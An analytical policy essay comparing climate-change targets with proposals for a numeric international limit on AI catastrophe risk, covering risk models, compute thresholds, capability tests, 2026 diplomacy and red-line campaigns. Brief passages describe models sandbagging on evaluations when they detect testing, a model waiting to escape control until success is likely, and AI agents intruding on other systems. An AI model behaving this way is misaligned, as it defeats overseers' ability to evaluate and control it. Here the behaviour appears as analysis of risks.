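(1 − 1/1,000,000)^3,000,000 ≈ 5%.

The risk would also have to stay the same throughout that time. Developers release new models every few months, so ten safe years with old models provide little evidence about the next one. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the higher estimate, but it would come too late to be useful.

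### What risk models can estimate today

Aircraft engineers have never watched a system for a billion hours either, so they break a possible disaster into smaller failures that happen often enough to count, and then calculate how likely those failures are to combine. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace the large-scale use of this method to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. They brought together 22 experts to discuss whether a similar method could work for AI.

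The method needs a list of possible failures, which nobody has for a general-purpose AI model, so researchers have concentrated on narrower dangers. They have got furthest with cyberattacks, where they can start from a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers use. They divide an attack into steps, estimate from past data how often attackers try and succeed, and then ask experts how much AI changes each number. The experts base their answers partly on how well models do in hacking tests. In its simplest form, the calculation is

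expected yearly damage = attacks per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

For instance, if there are 100 attacks a year, each with a 2% chance of success, and each successful attack does $50 million of damage, the expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attacks and raises the chance of success to 3%, the expected damage triples to $300 million. These numbers are invented, but a real model works similarly, with a range of values for each input.

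The result depends heavily on how the steps relate to one another. Imagine an attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds with a probability of

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%.

But if the same skill decides every step, an attacker who manages one will manage them all, and the probability that the whole attack succeeds is 50%. AI probably makes this more common, since a model that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at hiding it too. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models still treat the steps as independent. Dropping that assumption is hard because an attack with ten steps has 45 pairs of steps that might be related.

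Risk models also leave out any scenario that nobody thought of or had time to study, so many of their results are lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a developer has exceeded a ceiling of one in a million, but not that the developer has stayed under it. Risk models are better for comparing safeguards. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage from cyberattacks and still show the same safeguard preventing more of it.

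Loss of control is much harder to model than cyberattacks because it has no historical cases and no catalogue of the steps involved. Nobody can check a model of it against past events, as an insurer can check a flood model against flood records. The model is also meant to help prevent the event that would provide such a record.

Researchers rely on expert judgement in place of records, but few experts understand both AI and the danger in question. Some researchers have therefore tried using language models as simulated experts, though Kauk's results are a reason for caution. In November 2026 Kauk put the question from the 2023 survey to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human researchers gave. But 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were probably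 repeating published estimates. They may agree because they were trained on the same polls, unlike independent temperature records, which agree because they measure the same planet.

### Training compute and the draft agreement

Training compute is the number of calculations that a developer uses to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run. Like a tonne of CO2 emissions, a training run can be attributed to a particular party. Some developers don't publish the total, but an inspector with access to the chips could work it out.

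The most detailed plan for a compute limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers believe that superintelligence, AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks, could lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would apply two compute thresholds:

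| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No restriction |

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, used about four and five times that limit in training, respectively. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another one on that scale.

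The trouble is that a calculation does not have a fixed effect on danger. A tonne of CO2 emitted this year warms the planet by about as much as a tonne emitted in 1990. A calculation used in training achieves more each year, because researchers find better algorithms and better data. Suppose that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of g every year. A training run that is k times smaller than an earlier one then catches up with it after

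log k ÷ log g years.

Nobody can be sure what g will be in future, so the table shows three possible values.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Years until a run at the upper limit matches gpt-oss-120B (k = 5) | Years until an unrestricted run matches today's upper limit (k = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

If efficiency triples every year, then about four years after the agreement starts, a developer could build the equivalent of a model at today's upper limit without telling anyone. To prevent this, the coalition would have to lower its thresholds by the same factor. Four years of threefold gains would bring the upper limit down to

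10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²² FLOP,

which is barely above the level that needs no approval today. Nardo's proposed ceiling moves in the opposite direction, rising by 58% a year. Combined with a threefold gain in efficiency, it would let the effective size of the largest training run grow nearly fivefold every year.

Scher and colleagues address this problem in several ways. They set the thresholds low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and setting them too high could be disastrous. The coalition could change the thresholds later. A small executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, partly to allow quick changes. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, the main cause of the drift.

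The research restrictions are the most important of these measures and probably the hardest to enforce. Large numbers of chips are easier to detect than a new algorithm, which may begin as an idea in someone's notebook, because they use a lot of electricity and come from a small number of factories. Scher and colleagues point to existing government restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research, but those fields depend on materials that inspectors can look for. They also admit that by the time an agreement comes into force, models trained at the limit will be more capable than models of that size are today, "potentially much more".

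A limit on chips backs up the limit on calculations. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each one performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, an unmonitored group of 16 would reach the upper limit after

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 62.5 million seconds,

or about two years. It would pass the monitoring threshold in about a week. The chip limit is therefore a reasonable safeguard against prohibited training runs but a weak one against unapproved smaller runs, and it gets weaker as algorithms improve. After one threefold gain, the same 16 chips would need only eight months to match what had taken two years.

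Compute also differs from emissions in how it adds up. If one small country cheats on its climate pledge, the world gets very slightly warmer, but one hidden training run could defeat a whole AI agreement, because most of the danger may come from a single model that is more capable than all the others. A count of training calculations also leaves out whatever happens after training. Jackson and colleagues prefer to assess an entire AI system, including the tools and software around the model, because these affect what it can do.

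### Capability tests and incident counts

If compute tracks danger less well over time because it measures only what goes into a model, an obvious alternative is to measure what the model can do. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that climate change and AI are similar in that many harms have a single source. Greenhouse gases lead to droughts, heatwaves and rising seas, and growing AI capability leads to disinformation, job losses and perhaps a loss of human control. But the essay also says a major difference is that people can measure warming objectively and can't do the same for AI capability.

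One of the better attempts comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, judged by how long they take a skilled person. The measure is regular and specific enough that the expert panel's organisers ask members to forecast it, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. But a longer task isn't necessarily more dangerous. A model that can do a week of bookkeeping is less worrying than one that can explain in a few minutes how to make a pathogen spread more easily. Longer tasks are also slow and expensive to test, because someone has to find out how long they take a person.

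Tests of dangerous skills, such as hacking or weapons design, are closer to the harm, but they show only that a model has an ability. The damage depends on who uses the model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. Improvements in the same skill can help both attackers and defenders, since a model that finds flaws in software is also useful to the people who repair it.

Tests also go out of date. Once every leading model gets nearly full marks, a test can't measure further progress, like a thermometer that stops at 40°C. Researchers then have to write a harder test, and its scores can't be compared with the old ones. Global temperature records also have breaks and adjustments, but scientists don't have to replace the scale every couple of years.

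Another problem is that models may recognise tests, a worry that workshop participants raised with Jackson and colleagues. A model that detects it is being evaluated might behave more cautiously than it would in ordinary use, or do badly on purpose at a dangerous task, and either would make it look safer than it is. A model can underperform on a task it can do, but it can't solve a hard problem beyond its ability unless it has seen the answer or found a way to cheat. A high score on a dangerous-skill test is therefore better evidence that a model has the skill than a low score is that it lacks it. A safety limit would rely on the weaker evidence, because developers would comply by showing low scores.

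Experiments with people avoid some of these difficulties. In an uplift study, researchers give novices a hard task, such as a hacking challenge, and measure how much a model helps them. Participants in the Paris discussion the OECD co-hosted considered human studies crucial for tracking known risks and finding new ones. Uplift studies give better evidence of actual danger than benchmarks do, but they are slow, and developers may release a better model before a study ends.

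Comparisons with the world before AI are getting harder too. For AI misuse, the equivalent of the pre-industrial baseline would be the number of attacks people carry out without AI. That baseline is disappearing as attackers adopt AI in ways nobody notices, and researchers may soon be able to measure it only through experiments.

Incident counts measure harm that has occurred, so they don't depend on a theory of how capability becomes danger. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) describes incidents that could already be counted, in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems in 2026. People could also trace each of these incidents to a company.

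Many other incidents are harder to record. Companies may keep quiet about their failures, so a company that reports honestly may look worse than one that says nothing. Investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, and databases of software flaws usually don't record AI involvement even when it is known.

The total also has to be set against how much people use AI. If incidents rise by 50% while use doubles, the rate per use has fallen by

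1 − 1.5 ÷ 2 = 25%.

Aviation regulators can divide accidents by flight hours, but AI has no standard unit of use. It also has no standard definition of a serious incident. California's SB-53 sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Forecasting Research Institute asks about at least 50 deaths or $100 billion.

Even a complete count of incidents might be of little use for estimating the risk of extinction. Seismologists can estimate how often large earthquakes happen from the number of small ones, because the two are related fairly regularly. Nobody has found such a relation for AI. Small incidents might warn of a large one, or they might lead companies to fix the faults that would have caused it. A model that would try to escape human control only when it was likely to succeed might cause no incidents beforehand.

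### Whether an agreed number could bring in the missing science

On this evidence, AI seems to have no equivalent of temperature, which is a reasonable argument for waiting until one is found before setting a numeric limit. The best argument against waiting is that European ministers adopted the 2°C target in 1996, more than a decade before scientists established that warming rises almost in a straight line with total CO2 emissions.

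The German advisory council had calculated a total in 1995, but it was a long way from the modern figure. It allowed nearly 1,600 billion tonnes of carbon, equivalent to about 5,900 billion tonnes of CO2, for another 1.3°C of warming. On the IPCC's later best estimate, that much warming corresponds to

1.3 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 2,900 billion tonnes of CO2,

even before allowing for other greenhouse gases. The council's total was about twice as large as it should have been. The 2°C limit survived the correction, and having a limit gave scientists a reason to work out the correct total. With 1.5°C the effect was more direct, because governments adopted the goal and then asked the IPCC to study it.

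Something similar may have begun for AI. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling catastrophic risks, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what those methods are. Several groups have since proposed methods. An agreed limit would increase demand for such work, and probably funding for it.

However, when politicians chose 2°C, temperature records already went back more than a century, and physicists had understood for about as long why CO2 warms the planet. The limit encouraged scientists to connect CO2 and temperature, both of which they could already measure. A limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe would require researchers to connect something they can measure to a probability they can only estimate. More research would improve the estimates, but no observation would show that a figure of one in a million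 was right. The climate precedent is more encouraging for a limit on something that people can observe, such as the results of uplift studies or the number of serious incidents.

The most convincing sign that the science was catching up would be risk models that correctly predict results they weren't built from. Cybercrime offers an early test. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects them to reach $35 billion in 2028 if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid. If forecasts like these keep turning out roughly right, there will be more reason to trust similar methods on rarer and more serious attacks.

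Separate teams should also reach similar estimates for the same scenario without seeing one another's work. Agreement alone wouldn't be enough. In Kauk's study, language models released from March 2026 onwards agreed more closely about extinction than older ones did, but this may only mean that they share more training data.

The equivalent of the carbon budget for compute would be a published conversion between training compute and dangerous skills that an independent group updates every year. For incidents, it would be a reporting system that companies trust enough to use. Workshop participants suggested NASA's aviation safety reporting scheme as a model, because airlines had been reluctant to give information about incidents directly to their regulator.

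All of this would have to happen much faster than it did for climate. Scientists had more than ten years to improve the carbon budget after the European decision, and a tonne of CO2 had the same effect throughout. But if training efficiency tripled every year for ten years, a developer could match a training run prohibited today with about 1/59,000 of the compute.

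## Whether states could agree on one number for AI risk

Governments adopted the 2°C target in Cancún 35 years after Nordhaus's rough guess. By then almost every country belonged to the climate convention, the IPCC had been reporting on the science for two decades, and the island states were campaigning for a stricter limit. If agreement on an AI limit took as long after Nardo's 2023 proposal, it would come in 2058.

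It took 21 annual climate conferences to produce the Paris Agreement, and its emissions cuts aren't binding. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) compares the climate and AI talks and concludes that AI governance can't wait that long. AI diplomacy has produced meetings and declarations much faster, but none of the declarations sets a numeric limit on AI risk.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

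AI has no equivalent of the climate convention, only a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless reduced, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for international prohibitions. This is the closest thing to a promise of a risk tolerance, but each company promised only for itself, and none of the twelve safety frameworks that followed contained a probability. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. A year later, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed one in Delhi. The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* reports that the Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI.

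The UN now has two permanent forums on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the nearest equivalent of the IPCC. Its brief of November 2026 was about helping countries test AI systems in their own languages. Governments would need to ask it about a limit for it to play the role that the IPCC played for 1.5°C. The other forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, according to UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026).

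Interest rose quickly after that. In September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly, compared with three in 2017, as Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports. Governments also produced several new texts that autumn:

| Text | Governments behind it | United States and China | What it says about limits |
|---|---|---|---|
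| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 | Both signed | Nothing concrete |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 21 at first, 32 by 20 November | Neither signed at launch | A new body might convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 | 9 at first, 18 by 23 November | Neither signed at launch | Signatories will set up a common framework for evaluating models and managing risk |
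| Shenzhen talks, 19 November 2026 | 2 | Both agreed | "Minimum guardrails" |

The text with the most signatures has the least substance, as one might expect after Copenhagen. The September call, which Norway and Finland led, comes closest to setting a limit. But *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it only calls on UN members to consider creating the new supervisory body and leaves the thresholds for later. Britain, France and Japan had not joined the call at launch, though all three signed the Paris Declaration, which doesn't propose such a body.

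UN secretary-general António Guterres asked governments at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November to begin discussing a broader common framework for managing AI risk, with shared safety measures and independent evaluation of advanced models. He wants it within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), although he leaves office at the end of December. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already said, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation" (quoted in Global Issues). Countries would use the framework to build national systems.

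### The American, Chinese and European positions

The United States is the main obstacle to a global number for AI risk. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and said, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). He repeated his opposition to global rules in Shenzhen in November.

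However, Trump has been willing to make agreements with China. In September he and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. Xi asked for the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two governments could therefore still negotiate a limit themselves, but they are a long way from agreeing on a probability. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition, and they can't set a limit on its risk without one.

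The European Union is the most willing of the three to make rules. Its AI Act already bans some uses as an "unacceptable risk", and the European Commission signed the September call. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency.

American opposition may not last. The United States reportedly resisted the 2°C target in about 2007 but accepted it in 2009 under a new president. By then, though, Europe had been promoting the target for thirteen years, and no government is yet promoting a numeric limit on AI risk.

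### The campaign for red lines

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Their examples include bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, on AI that can copy itself without human permission, and on AI that people can't shut down if they lose control of it.

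The organisers chose prohibitions because they saw them as the "lowest common denominator" for governments that otherwise distrust each other. Two rival states can both want to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions without agreeing on how likely a disaster is. A president would also find a ban easier to defend in public, because signing a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year means formally accepting some chance of mass death, and signing a ban does not appear to.

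The organisers hesitated over mentioning extinction and decided against it because they expected that most heads of state and organisations would then refuse to sign. They wrote instead about losing "meaningful human control". Early conversations with possible signatories had suggested that policymakers found this more concrete, and in most scenarios that end in extinction, humans lose control first.

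More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed at the launch. By mid-2026, over 300 people and 90 organisations had signed, including 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes. The wording also drew signatures from both sides of the US-China rivalry, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, the Chinese developer Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

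This is useful but limited evidence about wording, because nobody circulated a second version with the word "extinction" to see how many people would sign. A one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety in 2023 contained the word, and hundreds of people signed it, though most were scientists and executives rather than politicians. So the organisers may be right about politicians in particular. The Paris Declaration, which serving leaders signed, refers to "loss of control" and doesn't mention extinction.

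The signatories also didn't have to agree on where the lines should be, because the campaign endorses no specific red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The climate convention likewise left "dangerous" undefined. In both cases, the easiest thing to agree on was that there should be a limit.

The organisers have since tried to narrow it down. They held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six dangers came up every time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. They say these emerged independently, which is doubtful because the same campaign convened all the workshops. Still, a list of six topics is a more realistic start for negotiations than no list.

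### What came of the deadline

The campaign had described two acceptable results for the end of 2026. The General Assembly could start a resolution that welcomed a set of red lines and invited negotiations, or a group of ministers could launch treaty negotiations. Governments had done neither by early December.

*U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (Arete News, 2026) reports that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for red lines and common safety limits in September. The "agreed thresholds" in his call are close to what the campaign wanted. Developers who signed the Paris Declaration also moved in the campaign's direction by promising mechanisms to shut down their own models. But CeSIA complained that the Paris text lacked enforcement power, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

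The clearest new red line came from the two governments that signed neither text at launch. The United States and China had agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). There is no sign that the campaign caused this, but it supports the organisers' view that rivals can agree on a prohibition. It also shows how vague a prohibition can be, since an officer who approves a hundred AI-selected targets in an hour is involved in every decision.

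When the letter came out, Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* called it unlikely that the United States and China would slow down to enact red lines. The two countries have not slowed down, and the red lines they have accepted so far concern how armies use AI and don't restrict how capable a model can be.

### Few developers, and strong reasons to compete

The best reason for optimism about AI is that so few countries matter. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. Perlo thinks India, Russia and Brazil are unlikely ever to matter in AI as much as they do in greenhouse gas emissions. Two governments could therefore reach an agreement covering

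75% + 15% = 90%

of the capacity, without the consensus of nearly 200 countries that the climate talks need.

But when so few countries matter, each can wreck the agreement. Without the United States, the remaining countries have 25% of the capacity, and without China as well, they have only 10%. When the United States left the Paris Agreement, Germany's emissions cuts still reduced warming, but a German decision not to build an AI model does very little to reduce the risk from an American one.

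Governments without leading developers can get around this in two ways. They can deal with the companies directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration although their own government did not, but Google and Meta did not sign. Governments can also set conditions on access to their markets. President Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles before they can sell in a country, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. It would work best if adopted by a government with a large market, such as the EU, and it would do little about a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

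Governments probably also give up more by restraining AI than by cutting emissions. A country can replace a coal plant with solar panels without weakening its army, but giving up its most capable AI model would leave it with a worse one, possibly while its rivals keep theirs. Perlo points out that the dispute over China's exemption from emissions cuts at Kyoto turned American politicians against the protocol, even without the national security fears that now surround AI. The United States tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen summit, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the dispute over chips remained unresolved.

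A common ceiling on AI capabilities would be awkward wherever it was set. A ceiling below what American models can already do would end the United States' lead. One just above that level would let American developers keep their lead until others caught up, and chip controls are meant to delay that. Even governments that want more oversight are in the AI race. Macron told the General Assembly that the race was already under way and that France intended to take part.

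Governments also face a more serious scientific dispute than they did over climate. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, considers AI a possible threat to human existence, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called such claims "complete B.S." (quoted in Perlo). Perlo replies that the first climate conference met in 1995, years before the scientific consensus was strong, but still led to the binding Kyoto Protocol. This is a good argument for starting talks early but a weaker one for setting a number, because climate negotiators in 1995 could at least measure the temperature.

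### Who would play the part of the island states

The 1.5°C target came from countries that expected to lose their land. No such bloc exists for AI yet, though the Bridgetown summit is the closest thing to a start. Barbados, a Caribbean island state, co-hosted it, and Prime Minister Mia Mottley complained that small states often get no say in "the rules that affect them". Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI.

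The demands at Bridgetown differed from those of AOSIS, however. AOSIS asked large emitters to emit less, and its members never had to ask for a larger share of emissions themselves. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants in Bridgetown asked for investment in the Global South and for shared regional pools of AI chips. They also supported an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but many of these governments worry at least as much about missing out on AI as about being harmed by it.

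A more fundamental reason a bloc might not form around catastrophic risk is that human extinction would affect everyone, so no group of countries has a stronger claim to be heard than the rest. Tuvalu, by contrast, has a special claim on climate change because sea-level rise threatens it long before it threatens Switzerland.

Disasters smaller than extinction would affect countries more unequally. High-income countries have about 500 teams for responding to cyber incidents, and low-income countries have six, according to figures Gill cited. If an AI agent attacked banks around the world, the countries without such teams would probably suffer most. Mottley agreed that an AI company should have to pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. Countries with demands like these could form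 a bloc. It would have good reason to want a limit on serious incidents, and less reason to use its influence to seek a limit on the yearly probability of extinction.

### Dividing one in 10,000

Suppose governments did agree on a probability, and allowed AI a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Ten developers each release twenty models a year. With equal shares, each release gets

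1/10,000 ÷ (10 × 20) = 1/2,000,000.

Adding up shares like this is a cautious method, because the chance that at least one release causes a catastrophe can't be higher than the sum of the separate chances. It does miss any catastrophe that only several models together could cause. The larger difficulty is that the share depends on choices that have nothing to do with how much risk governments accepted:

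| Assumption | Share for each release |
|---|---|
| Ten developers with twenty releases each | 1 in 2 million |
| An eleventh developer joins with twenty releases | 1 in 2.2 million |
| Ten developers, but each release stays in use for three years | 1 in 6 million |
| Ten developers, but only one release each is powerful enough to count | 1 in 100,000 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 60, and a developer could reasonably argue for the looser one. Most releases are small updates, so equal shares would reserve most of the permitted risk for models that don't need it. But someone would then have to decide which releases count, and every developer would prefer that its own releases not be counted.

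A new entrant makes the limit harder to divide. If it gets an equal share, the ten existing developers each lose about 9% of theirs. If it gets nothing, the limit protects established companies from competition, and a country whose first frontier developer starts late has no allowance. If it gets a full share while the others keep theirs, the total rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1.1 in 10,000. If each developer gets the same amount, companies could also split in two to get a second share.

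Governments would probably divide the total among countries first, and then they would be back in the dispute over fair shares of the carbon budget. If shares follow computing capacity, American developers may expose the world to a yearly risk of

0.75 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1 in 13,000.

If they follow population, the United States has about 4% of the world's people and gets

0.04 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 250,000.

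The first method rewards the country that is ahead, while the second would require that country to make its models almost twenty times safer than the first does. The problem is easier than with carbon in one way, because a yearly ceiling resets every January and nobody has to argue about how much of it rich countries used in the last century.

No existing institution could impose a division of the permitted risk among countries. The body proposed in the September call would set standards, check compliance and convene governments, which is already more than the United States has accepted. National regulators could divide a country's share among its own companies, but this would be harder than dividing Concorde's permitted risk, because the British regulators dealt with one aircraft and could ground it.

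### Three ways to write a limit

Governments that wanted a limit on AI risk could put a number in a treaty, put it in a non-binding declaration and review it later, or agree on red lines without any number.

| Design | Who has to agree at the start | Does someone have to divide it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in a treaty | Governments and, in many countries, parliaments | Yes, before it can bind a developer | Hard to ratify and hard to correct |
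| Number in a declaration, with a review | Leaders | Not at first | Nobody has to comply in the meantime |
| Red lines without a number | As few as two governments | No | Leaves out the risk from everything it permits |

A treaty would do the most for accountability, since courts and regulators could cite it and a company couldn't rewrite it. It is also the least likely of the three. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and Perlo blames negotiators who were too optimistic about what American politicians would accept. The same problem exists today because the US president rejects global rules altogether. A treaty would also fix a number while nobody can say whether it is wrong by a factor of ten or a thousand.

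Climate negotiators used a declaration to get from Copenhagen to Paris, with a scheduled review along the way. For AI, the Global Dialogue could hold such a review and the scientific panel could prepare it. The climate process took six years, which is far too slow for AI, so the reviews would have to be at least yearly. Reviewers could not measure a yearly probability of catastrophe, so the first number would also need to describe something people can observe. Serious incidents are a plausible choice, because signatories of the Paris Declaration have recognised the value of using a common classification for them (Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026)).

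Red lines avoid the allocation problem. A ban on models that people can't shut down applies equally to every developer, and a new entrant doesn't reduce what others are allowed to do. Two governments can start, and others can join later. The campaign cites the treaties on biological and chemical weapons as evidence that such bans work between enemies. The chemical weapons treaty has inspectors, who have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles, but the biological weapons treaty has none, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. The campaign also cites the landmine ban, which succeeded without the largest military powers. This precedent is less helpful, because a country that gives up landmines reduces the harm its own mines cause, whereas most countries have no frontier models to give up.

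A red line also needs a standard of proof. A developer can never be completely certain that a model won't escape human control, so regulators have to decide how much certainty to require. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, says developers should show through tests, "quantitative guarantees" or mathematical proofs that their models will not cross the lines. A quantitative guarantee is a probability, so it still requires a number, but regulators and engineers choose it instead of heads of state. American aviation regulation already works this way, since the one-in-a-billion figure appears only in the guidance and not in the rules themselves. For AI, governments could agree on the prohibition first and set the figure once someone knows how to test whether a model meets it, but until then each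 developer would be judging its own proof.
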